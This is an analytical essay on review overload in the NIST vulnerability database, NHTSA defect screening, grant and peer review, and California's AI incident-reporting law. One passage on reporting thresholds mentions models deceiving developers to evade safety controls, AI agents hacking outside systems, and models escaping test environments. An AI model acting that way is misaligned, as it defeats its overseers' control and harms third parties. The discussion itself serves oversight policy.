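Raters and auditors do most of their work before the public uses a model. After that, regulators learn about many of its faults from incident reports.

A report usually goes through five stages. Someone files it, and a screener decides whether it deserves a closer look. An analyst then adds the details others need to act, such as how severe the problem is and which products it affects. Security specialists call this step enrichment. Investigators look for the cause, and finally someone fixes the product, recalls it or warns its users.

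A report can stall at any of these stages. If a thousand people report a fault and nobody reads their reports, there is no investigation or recall, so the product looks safe to outsiders. Unlike a rejected grant applicant, who at least knows about the rejection, the next person hurt by the fault probably doesn't know that anyone reported it.

Laws on reporting AI incidents are too new to show how often this happens. There is much better evidence on software flaws and cars.

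### The database that stopped analysing every flaw

People who find a security flaw in software can submit it to a public catalogue, where it gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, copies each entry into its National Vulnerability Database. Its analysts then add a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. Security tools use these lists to check whether an organisation is running vulnerable software. If an entry has no list, a tool that depends on the database may miss the flaw.

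CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 48,171 new CVEs for 2025, about 6,000 more than the analysts enriched. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

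On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* lists the three groups that now get priority:

- flaws that attackers are known to have used, as listed by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", which a 2021 executive order defines to include operating systems, web browsers, and security and backup tools

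Everything else still appears in the database, labelled "Not Scheduled". NIST also decided to move every unenriched entry published before 1 March 2026 into that category. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has provided one. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular entry, and NIST will schedule the work "as resources allow".

The backlog held more than 27,000 entries at the end of 2025. Relabelling the old entries removes them from the queue without anyone having analysed them. NIST was open about this, but anyone who tracks only the number of entries awaiting analysis will see a large improvement.

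### Why did the analysts fall behind?

Growth in submissions is only part of the explanation. Analysts had generally kept up until February 2024, when NIST's contract for enrichment lapsed and the work almost stopped. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the lapse to a larger company's purchase of the contractor, which made the contractor ineligible for a renewal reserved for small businesses. Managers had known about this problem since July 2022. NIST didn't sign a new contract until May 2024, and the new team wasn't fully trained until November. CISA, which had paid for about half of the database in 2023, had also stopped contributing.

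NIST announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That required processing about 6,200 entries a month, but it has never managed more than 5,000. The inspector general estimated that a fully trained team doing nothing else could have processed about 5,300. NIST also had its analysts answering emails and working on another programme.

At 5,300 a month, the team would have processed 63,600 entries a year. That is about 15,000 more than arrived in 2025, and the surplus would have cleared the 13,000 entries that were waiting in June 2024. So NIST could probably have avoided most of the 2025 backlog with the analysts it already had. For 2026, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco expects 70,135 new CVEs, which would be too many even at that rate, although another forecast is closer to 50,000.

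Some of the work was also of doubtful value. NIST often added its own severity scores even though nearly 80% of the organisations that submit flaws already provided them. When the inspector general's specialists scored 69 flaws twice, with a different person each time, the two assessments matched exactly for only eight. CISA had started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 the two agencies had duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times.

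NIST accepted the recommendations but objected to the report. Its lawyers argued that the law requires NIST to score some flaws, and that the inspector general had ignored a surge in submissions that coincided with the rise of AI. Submissions did surge, but that doesn't explain why the work nearly stopped in early 2024.

### What the new priorities could miss

Starting with flaws that attackers are known to have used is sensible, since those are certain to be dangerous. But CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it and someone else has noticed. The other two groups include flaws that nobody has exploited yet, but only in certain software. A serious flaw in a program used mainly by small clinics or schools could fall outside all three groups. NIST acknowledged that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

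Attackers sometimes exploit flaws before analysts have examined them. Between February 2024 and December 2025, according to the inspector general's data, CISA listed 226 flaws as exploited that NIST had not yet analysed. Faster work would not have prevented all of those attacks, because attackers sometimes use a flaw before anyone has reported it. NIST said it was giving the 226 flaws priority, but it then took more than one working day to enrich 34% of them, or about 77. The inspector general chose the one-day standard, which is strict.

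Those figures predate the new rules. A fairly easy way to test the rules would be to count how many "Not Scheduled" flaws later appear on CISA's list. The count would be too low because it would leave out attacks nobody noticed, but it would give NIST some idea of what it is missing.

### One person and 330 complaints a day

At the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, one employee did all the initial screening of complaints from car owners. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) reports that nearly 78,000 complaints arrived in 2014, or about 330 per working day. The screener spent roughly half of each day on other duties, so if four hours were left for screening, each complaint got about 44 seconds.

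The screener forwarded about 10% of the complaints to eight specialists, who each received roughly four a day. Nothing ensured that anyone would look at the other 90% again. The screener estimated that between half and three-quarters of complaints named the wrong part of the car, and that a quarter had too little information to show whether there was a safety problem.

The inspector general was looking into why NHTSA had missed a defect in several General Motors models. The ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015) reports at least 124 deaths.

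Some owners had described the defect precisely. In September 2003 a driver reported that a Saturn Ion's engine had shut off three times when their knee hit the keys. Contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt wrote to NHTSA that the slightest touch to the ignition could turn the car off while it was moving.

These complaints arrived years before NHTSA set up that screening system in October 2010, so the overloaded screener can't be blamed for missing them. NHTSA staff also read some of the best evidence. In 2007 two employees reviewed the file on a fatal Cobalt crash, which included a report by a Wisconsin state trooper who thought the switch had probably moved and stopped the airbags from deploying. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalts switching off while being driven. Neither employee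 noted the connection, and officials later said that staff had been unsure when the airbags were supposed to deploy.

NHTSA considered investigating that November and decided against it without recording why. The employee who was supposed to keep watching the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over. More hours of quick screening would probably not have caught this defect. NHTSA needed people who understood airbags and had time to compare reports.

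NHTSA later hired more people. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), another audit by the same inspector general's office, found that staff in the divisions handling defects and recalls grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021. Screening also seems to have become more thorough. Of the 75,267 complaints received in 2019, 43% involved issues that needed further review, whereas the lone screener had forwarded 10%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

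Investigations did not speed up to match. In a sample from 2018 and 2019, 26 of 27 missed their deadlines. Preliminary evaluations, which are supposed to take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617. A smaller sample from 2021 averaged 296 days, but half were still open when the auditors counted. Staff blamed limited resources, heavy correspondence, slow replies from manufacturers and the time it took to word refusals tactfully. The new staff may have helped reports get past screening only to wait for investigation.

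The number of investigations is also a poor measure of how well an agency reads its reports. NHTSA opened about as many preliminary evaluations per year after the hiring as before it, partly because manufacturers often recall a car before an investigation starts. New investigations rose in 2025, even though the agency was losing more than a quarter of its staff, according to Carscoops. NHTSA opened 28 between mid-March and the end of November, compared with 21 in the same period of 2024, according to *Open for Business* by the law firm Sidley.

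### Who reads reports about AI?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Developers and members of the public can submit reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

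A developer's report can be brief. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Someone at the office may therefore have to ask the company for technical details.

The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public, so by default nothing happens to a public report. Reviewing a report is also different from investigating it. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, and only for breaking the law's requirements, so a developer that promptly reports a serious accident may have complied fully.

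It isn't clear how many people will read the reports. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists 1,914 positions at the Office of Emergency Services for 2026–27, but the office also handles disaster response, recovery and the state's emergency communications. Its staff now includes at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 with Ziosi and others. According to that report, how to sort incident information is one of the choices California still has to get right.

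Other governments are adding reporting duties. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states with incident-reporting laws. From January 2027, New York will give large developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". One incident could therefore produce reports to several offices, each with its own screener. Unless the offices share their work, they could duplicate it, as NIST and CISA did.

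There is no documented backlog of AI incident reports so far, and California's first yearly summary may not reveal one. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the summary's due date as 1 January 2027 and its subject as incidents that the office has *reviewed*, so a report that nobody had read would not appear. The legislature could fix this by also asking for the number of reports received.

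Public databases collect some incidents that developers don't have to report, but they rely heavily on the press. Editors at the AI Incident Database check public submissions, which are mostly links to news stories. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and sort news articles. Software can handle far more articles than editors can, but neither approach will find an incident inside a company if no journalist has heard about it.

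### How much should developers have to report?

California set a high threshold for reportable incidents. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, according to the National Law Review. So does harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls also counts. Many near misses would not meet any of these criteria.

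*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply to the hack by OpenAI's agents. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. In November the state published proposals to expand incident reporting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

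A broad duty to report has its own problems, as NHTSA found with car manufacturers. Manufacturers must send the agency quarterly counts of complaints, warranty claims and other possible signs of a defect, sorted into 24 categories, although a typical car has more than 15,000 components. The heads of NHTSA's investigative divisions told the inspector general that the counts were of little use because each manufacturer sorted incidents differently. Staff said that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. Staff could ask for the documents behind the counts, but as their workload grew, their requests fell from 23 a year to four.

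An invented example shows when a broad duty to report incidents is worth having. Suppose an office has 2,000 hours a year and a full review takes four hours. Under a narrow duty, it receives 100 reports, ten of them with an early warning of something serious. Under a broad duty, it receives 5,000 reports, 50 of them with early warnings. The office can then fully review 500 reports chosen at random, or skim all 5,000 for six minutes each and spend the remaining 1,500 hours on full reviews.

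| Duty and method | Full reviews | Early warnings found |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, read everything | 100 | 10 |
| Broad, read at random | 500 | 5 |
| Broad, skim that passes 10% of early warnings | 375 | 5 |
| Broad, skim that passes 60% of early warnings | 375 | 30 |

Under the broad duty, an office finds more only if the reviewers who skim reports pass on at least a fifth of the early warnings they see. An office that can't do that would do better with fewer reports, even though most of the warnings would never reach it.

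California is probably far from receiving more reports than it can investigate. If developers had to report 50 escapes a year and each took one person a month to investigate, the state would need about four full-time investigators. Some would take longer, especially if they left as many transcripts to read as the OpenAI hack did. But finding four or five people is much easier than reading 78,000 complaints, so a duty to report escapes seems manageable now.

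The NIST scientist Harold Booth told a conference in April that AI tools for finding flaws were adding to his team's work. If developers start using similar tools to detect and report their models' misbehaviour, the number of AI incident reports could grow as quickly as the number of flaw reports.

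## Which proposals lose when reviewers are overloaded?

People who run AI safety programmes often say they lack reviewers, but they rarely keep records of what they turn away. Better evidence of who loses comes from companies choosing research projects, landlords choosing tenants and the US government funding medical research.

Two research teams measured decision makers' workload, and both studied what happens to unfamiliar ideas. The other researchers found a bias or a gap between groups but didn't measure the effect of workload. Overload might make those problems worse, but their data can't show whether it does.

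### Unfamiliar ideas

Piezunka and Dahlander (2015), in *Distant search, narrow attention*, studied how 922 organisations responded to 105,127 suggestions they had invited from outsiders online. They measured how far each suggestion was from what the organisation already knew, using content distance and what they call structural and personal distance. Organisations were less likely to pay attention to suggestions that were distant on any of these measures, and the effect was stronger when they had more suggestions to deal with.

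In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka compares staff who review suggestions to someone returning from holiday to a full inbox, who answers the easy messages first. He adds that many organisations feel pressure to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions. When more suggestions arrive, staff have to act on more of them, and simple ideas are the quickest way to meet the target. If the target is the main reason staff favour simple ideas, dropping it would help even without more staff.

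The sample is large, but the crowds were not assigned at random, and popular organisations may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Attention also doesn't measure merit, so busy staff may have been right to skip distant suggestions if those were usually less useful.

*Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) uses more detailed records from a single engineering consultancy working in over 40 countries. Any employee could ask for research money, and panels of senior staff decided how much of the request to grant. The records cover all 556 applications from 2006 to 2008, including the 126 that got nothing. Panels considered 44 proposals at a time on average, and as many as 118.

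The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by listing its technical keywords and calculating the share of possible pairs that had never appeared together in the firm's directory of staff expertise. A proposal combining two subjects that no employee had combined would score high. The researchers measured workload by the total length of the other proposals at the same meeting.

Panels gave the largest share of the requested money to proposals of medium novelty. Criscuolo and colleagues concluded that busy panels turned away from novel projects, but their published coefficients support a narrower conclusion. The table shows the effect those coefficients imply for proposals at four levels of novelty when a panel's workload rises from average to one standard deviation above average.

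| Share of keyword pairs new to the firm | Where this falls among the proposals | Change in predicted share of money granted |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | A quarter are less novel | −0.25 |
| 23% | Average | −0.18 |
| 38% | A tenth are more novel | −0.24 |
| 60% | Near the maximum | −0.67 |

These changes are on the statistical model's scale, which has no floor at zero, so the real losses would often be smaller. Every kind of proposal did worse when the panel was busy. Fairly novel proposals lost about as much as fairly familiar ones, and only the few most unusual proposals lost much more.

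The researchers also reported that panels' preferred level of novelty fell when the panels were busy. According to their coefficients, it fell only for applicants who did not share an office with a panel member. For the rest, who made up more than half the sample, it rose slightly.

A second piece of evidence comes from the panel that judged about half of the proposals, where novel projects did worse when they were discussed later in the meeting. This fits the idea that tired or hurried people fall back on what they know, although whoever set the agenda may have put certain kinds of project last.

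One panel member said that when a proposal fell outside their own field, they were somewhat influenced by who had applied and very influenced by which colleagues had posted comments on it. Proposals with longer endorsements from the firm's leaders also tended to get more money. A good idea that no senior colleague had noticed would therefore have been harder to get funded, whatever the workload. The firm kept little or no information on how unfunded projects would have turned out, so nobody can tell whether the panels' caution hurt it.

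Scientists judging grant proposals seem to have a similar preference for moderate novelty. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school. They had 142 researchers score 150 short proposals from 1 to 10. Each researcher scored 15 proposals, assigned at random, without knowing who had written them. The experimenters measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million medical articles.

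With other features held constant, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, while at low levels of novelty a small increase raised the score.

The estimate is somewhat uncertain. At about 14 scores per proposal, its 689 scores cover only around 50 proposals. It also depends heavily on statistical controls for topic, author and format. Without them, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the controls remove misleading differences between proposals, and they may be right. But they also acknowledge that very novel proposals may really be worse on average.

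Every evaluator had 15 proposals, so the experiment can't show whether a heavier load would increase the penalty. Its evidence on who should review is firmer. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant pairings. Proposals were assigned at random, so this difference must come from the evaluators. Ranking the proposals by their closest experts' scores moved them by an average of about 32 places out of 150.

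A shortage of specialists could therefore help some unfamiliar proposals. If a funder sends proposals in established fields to experts and gives the rest to whoever is free, proposals from new fields will get more lenient reviewers. This could offset some of the penalty for novelty, although nobody has tested the two effects together under a heavy workload.

### Unfamiliar people

Reviewers may also neglect an application because of who sent it. In the model by Bartoš and colleagues described earlier, decision makers read closely only when reading is likely enough to change their minds. An invented example shows what happens as reviewers get busier and have less time to read.

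Suppose quality within each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the bar is at 0, and reading an application reveals its exact quality. A reviewer who doesn't read an application has to go by the group's average. If a group averages 0.5 below the bar, reading gains the reviewer an average of 0.20 per application, by finding the ones that are good enough. If the group averages 1 below the bar, good applications are rarer and reading gains only 0.08. The gains are the same for groups that average 0.5 or 1 above the bar, where reading catches applications that aren't good enough.

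Each cell in the table gives the share of the favoured group that passes, followed by the share of the disfavoured group.

| Average quality of the favoured and disfavoured groups | Reading costs less than 0.08 | Reading costs 0.08 to 0.20 | Reading costs more than 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and −1 (few pass) | 31%, 16% | 31%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| +1 and +0.5 (most pass) | 84%, 69% | 100%, 69% | 100%, 100% |
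| +1 and −0.5 (bar between the groups) | 84%, 31% | 100%, 31% | 100%, 0% |

A moderate shortage of time widens the gap between the groups from 15 points to 31, whether few applicants pass or most do. Reviewers read only the favoured group's applications when few pass, and only the disfavoured group's when most do.

When most applicants pass, a severe shortage of reviewer time can help the disfavoured group. Reviewers who are too busy to read anything approve everyone, including the 31% of that group they would otherwise have rejected. Selective attention can also help the disfavoured group when the bar lies between the two groups. At the middle cost, reviewers read only the disfavoured group's applications, and 31% pass. If reviewers left those applications unread too, none would pass.

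Most grant programmes resemble the top row, since they turn down most applicants. If a funder there is short of time and expects slightly less of newcomers, that is enough for it to stop reading their proposals, even if it doesn't dislike them.

Bartoš and colleagues tested the model by answering 1,800 Czech advertisements for flats with emails from invented applicants. When the email gave only a name, landlords invited 78% of applicants with typical Czech names to a viewing, but only 41% of those with Roma or Vietnamese names. Other emails linked to a personal page with the applicant's job, education and smoking habits. Landlords opened the page for 41% of the minority applicants and 33% of the majority ones. Employers in the Czech Republic and Germany, who rejected most applicants, instead put less effort into reading minority applicants' CVs.

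The link also seems to have helped minority applicants. The gap in invitations was 37 points without it and 23 with it. Giving reviewers information they can check quickly may therefore protect unfamiliar applicants, although some landlords may simply have been impressed that the applicant had a web page. Most landlords didn't open the page, even though it took one click.

The experiments measured how much people read, which few studies of discrimination do. They did not vary how busy those people were, so the prediction that a moderate shortage widens the gap comes from the model.

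### The racial gap at the NIH

From 2000 to 2006, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, funded 29.3% of new R01 applications led by white scientists and 17.1% of those led by Black scientists. R01s are a standard type of research grant. The figures come from an analysis by Donna Ginther and colleagues, described in *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health*. According to *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, the gap persists, and peer review is the largest single factor in which applications are funded.

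According to *Steps towards equity in research*, a later study by Hoppe and colleagues identified three places where the gap arises: the decision to discuss an application, the score it receives, and the applicant's choice of topic.

Members of a review panel read applications before they meet, then discuss only some of them. If a panel doesn't discuss an application, a member who likes it has no chance to persuade the others. So if hurried reviewers were overlooking unfamiliar applicants, we would expect a gap at this stage. But the gap could also come from differences in the applications, and it doesn't show that busier panels have larger gaps.

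Topic choice is harder to interpret. Black applicants more often proposed work on subjects such as community and population health, where proposals are less likely to be funded. *Steps towards equity in research* suggests that panels may be less enthusiastic about these subjects because their members come from scientists the NIH already funds.

In *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021), who all worked at the NIH, objected that the earlier analysis had left out differences in funding between the agency's institutes. An application to an institute that can afford fewer grants may lose even with the same score as one funded elsewhere. More reviewer time would not help that applicant, because the institute is short of money. Extra reviewers might help if panels were undervaluing the subject, but only if they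 knew the subject well.

### Why the record hides the losers

A funder that wants to know whether it is rejecting good proposals will usually look at its past grants, but these show outcomes only for the proposals it funded, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a fund receives 100 proposals, backs 20 and later judges that 15 of those succeeded, a success rate of 75%. Its records would be the same whether two or 40 of the 80 rejected proposals would have succeeded.

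Donors and colleagues will see the five failures, but nobody will see the successes that rejected proposals would have had. Staff who want to avoid criticism therefore have a reason to reject anything doubtful.

If newcomers' funded projects succeed much more often than those of established applicants, the fund may be holding newcomers to a higher standard. But a few outstanding newcomers could raise their group's success rate even if the fund treated borderline cases from both groups alike.

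A related problem, *range restriction*, can make reviewers look worse at judging proposals than they are. It arises when a researcher checks whether scores predict results but has results only for high-scoring proposals. The winners' scores are close together, so they can't explain much of the difference in how the projects turn out.

Suppose scores and later results would correlate at 0.50 if a fund backed every proposal, and both follow a bell curve. The fund backs the top 20% by score. Among those winners, the scores vary only 0.47 times as much as among all proposals. If r is the full correlation and u is this ratio, the correlation among the winners is

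r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

which comes to 0.26. Scores that would explain 25% of the variation in results across all proposals explain only about 7% among the winners. A researcher who saw only the winners might decide that the reviewers were little better than a lottery. Yet in this example, the average winner would outperform the average reject by nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation.

The same difficulty affects any attempt to test whether NIH scores predict what scientists later produce. The NIH can count the papers from a grant it made, but not the papers that a rejected applicant would have written with the same money. A weak link between scores and papers among funded grants therefore doesn't prove that the panels can't tell good applications from bad ones. Even if the link were strong, the panels might still be wrongly rejecting applications from a group or subject they undervalue.

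Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review and concluded that it is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. That is plausible, partly because good proposals are closer in quality and so harder to rank. But he notes that these experiments don't observe true scientific quality. They can show that a change in procedure altered reviewers' decisions, but usually not whether it improved them.

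### How to count false rejections

A reviewing body can get around part of this problem by fully reviewing a random sample of its triage rejections, as suggested earlier. For example, about 700 applications to the UK's Alignment Project missed the shortlist. At two hours each, reviewing 50 of them would take 100 hours, compared with 1,400 hours for all 700.

If five of the 50 passed, the best estimate is that 70 of the 700 deserved to pass, though the true number could plausibly be from about 25 to 150. If none passed, up to about 40 could still have deserved to. A sample this size can distinguish a serious problem from a small one, but it can't show much about particular groups. A body worried about proposals from newcomers or with unusual ideas should sample more of them.

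Full reviews contain errors too. In the earlier model of noisy reviews, one two-hour review per proposal led the fund to back 108 of 800 bad proposals, or 13.5%. At that rate, about seven of 50 bad proposals would pass by luck, so five passes might all be errors. Two or three other reviewers should read every proposal that passes. The body should also mix the sample with shortlisted proposals and hide which are which, because reviewers who know that colleagues have rejected a proposal may look for reasons to agree.

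Duplicate reviews can measure reviewer noise, and a small change would show whether a heavy workload causes bias. The body could randomly assign reviewers to read either ten or 20 randomly chosen proposals in the same number of hours, with some proposals going to both groups. If the busier reviewers gave systematically lower scores to the unfamiliar proposals, workload would be the cause. This comparison wouldn't require knowing how good the proposals really were. Boudreau and colleagues already randomised who read what, so a similar experiment would only need to vary the number of proposals per reviewer.

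Like agreement between hurried raters, agreement between duplicate reviews can't reveal a mistake or prejudice that all the reviewers share.

The body can also follow up rejected applicants a few years later to see who found money elsewhere and what they did with it. This is cheap if applicants agree to it when they apply, but it misses many people. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects. Those who carry on are likely to be more determined or better connected than the rest, and some will do worse than they would have with the original grant.

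Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff is a fairer test, because the two groups should be similar at the start. But it provides little evidence about proposals that reviewers rejected at a glance, where a shortage of time is likely to do the most damage. To learn about those, the body would have to fund a few at random and track the results.

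## What happens to peer review when submissions outgrow reviewers?

NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, up from 21,575 in 2025 and 9,122 in 2021. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the 2026 papers required about 184,000 hours of reviewing, or 92 years of full-time work, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. Submissions to ICML, another large machine-learning conference, doubled from 12,107 in 2025 (RIKEN AIP, 2025) to 24,661 in 2026 (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026).

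Research funders have seen a similar surge. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders in six countries rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

### Have reviewers kept up?

NeurIPS recruited reviewers about as fast as submissions grew, at least until 2025.

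| Year | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,678 | 1,474 | 1.1 | unknown |
| 2021 | 9,122 | over 8,000 | 1.1 | 12.9 |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.1 | 13.0 |

Area chairs are researchers who manage the reviews of a batch of papers and recommend decisions. The 2014 figures come from that year's programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence. The 2021 figures come from *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), by that year's chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), and the 2025 figures from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

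The number of reviewers doesn't measure their hours or expertise, though. The 2025 chairs wrote that recruiting on this scale makes inexperienced people more likely to handle a paper, and that they had taken on more first-time area chairs. AAAI, another AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) reports that it also told reviewers to "do your best" with papers outside their expertise. Reviewer capacity may therefore have fallen even where the number of reviewers kept up with submissions.

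Some funders can't keep expanding their review panels. At the European Research Council (ERC), panels meet for a week to compare proposals. Munger's *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* quotes an ERC statement that some panels now have more than 250 applications and that a panel can only get so big before it stops working as a group. If a panel discussed all 250 in a 40-hour week, it would have less than 10 minutes for each.

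### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Applications to 12 research funders rose by 17% from 2022 to 2024, then by about a third in 2025. James Wilsdon, who analysed them with Geraint Rees, thinks generative AI probably caused a significant part of the increase. But he and Rees wrote that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how AI use affected the numbers, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

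Growth in applications varied widely between funders, which is a reason for caution about attributing it to AI. Applications to the British Academy grew by 14% and those to the EU fellowships by 142%, although both groups of applicants could use the same chatbots. The European Commission attributes the latest rise in fellowship applications to researchers based outside the EU, according to Science|Business's *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. The two explanations overlap, because AI makes it easier for someone abroad to write a polished application in English. Denmark's science minister, Christina Egelund, told Science|Business that applications, possibly AI-generated, were overrunning her country's public funders.

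Conferences were growing long before chatbots could write a paper. NeurIPS submissions rose more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021 as machine learning became more popular. They grew little from then until 2022, staying above 9,000 a year, and then more than doubled in the next three years. That timing is consistent with a contribution from AI tools, but also with the influx of people and money into the field after ChatGPT. Zhong adds that authors face almost no immediate penalty for submitting unfinished work or resubmitting rejected papers unchanged.

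### When two committees judged the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and sent each to two separate committees. Each paper's authors answered both sets of reviews, and the conference accepted the paper if either committee recommended it.

In 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. This time the reviewers didn't know that a second committee had the same paper.

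| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| One committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | about 50% | 51% |
| One committee's rejected papers that the other accepted | 17.5% | 15% |

A paper accepted by one of the 2021 committees had only an even chance of being accepted by the other. This was still clearly better than random selection, under which each committee would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted.

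Some of the disagreement was over papers near the acceptance threshold. The organisers showed some of the chairs what the other committee had decided. In 48% of their answers, the chairs described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite conclusions.

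A stricter standard would not have made the choices more reliable. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three. If NeurIPS had accepted only papers picked for special presentations, a second committee would have rejected 89% of them.

In the simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to these experiments, a paper ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% has only a 51% chance of acceptance, although it ranks high enough to deserve it. About one in ten accepted papers comes from the bottom half of the ranking.

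Agreement between committees can't show whether either was right, so Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace to another outlet, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

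Range restriction explains part of this, because the accepted papers' scores were close together. But if scores and citations had correlated at 0.50 across all submissions, the formula given earlier would still give a correlation of about 0.27 among the accepted papers. The real correlation across all submissions was probably below 0.50, though citations measure popularity as well as quality.

### Has growth made reviewing less reliable?

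Both experiments took place before the current surge in submissions, so they provide a baseline but can't show how overload affects peer review. Submissions grew fivefold between the two experiments, and disagreement did not increase.

More recently, *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public review scores from ICLR, a third large machine-learning conference, to estimate how often a second committee would have reversed decisions made between 2017 and 2025. Submissions grew about 24-fold over that period, but the estimated reversal rate stayed between about 20% and 25%, with no clear trend. When Huang assumed two reviewers per paper in every year, the rate rose by 0.6 percentage points a year. Including withdrawn papers reduced that increase to 0.2 points a year, which could easily be due to chance.

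Huang's estimates may understate how noisy reviewers are. Huang had only the final scores, recorded after reviewers had read each other's comments, and discussion can make reviewers look more consistent than they were. A check against the 2021 experiment also couldn't rule out the possibility that reviewers were about twice as noisy as the model estimated.

Stable agreement could also hide a decline in review quality. If hurried reviewers all rely on polished writing or the number of experiments, they may agree as often as careful reviewers did. The 2025 chairs described one such problem, in which some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors but remained critical in private.

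The data therefore don't show that growth has made decisions more random, but they end in 2025, before NeurIPS grew by another 42% and ICML doubled.

### Could overload feed itself?

As described earlier, Bergstrom and Gross worry that overload and inaccurate review could feed each other in a cycle. Their model starts with authors who have a rough idea of how good their papers are. Submitting to a leading journal costs an author *c*, mostly in time and delay, and publication there is worth *v*. An author with a chance *a* of acceptance submits if

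*v* × *a* ≥ *c*.

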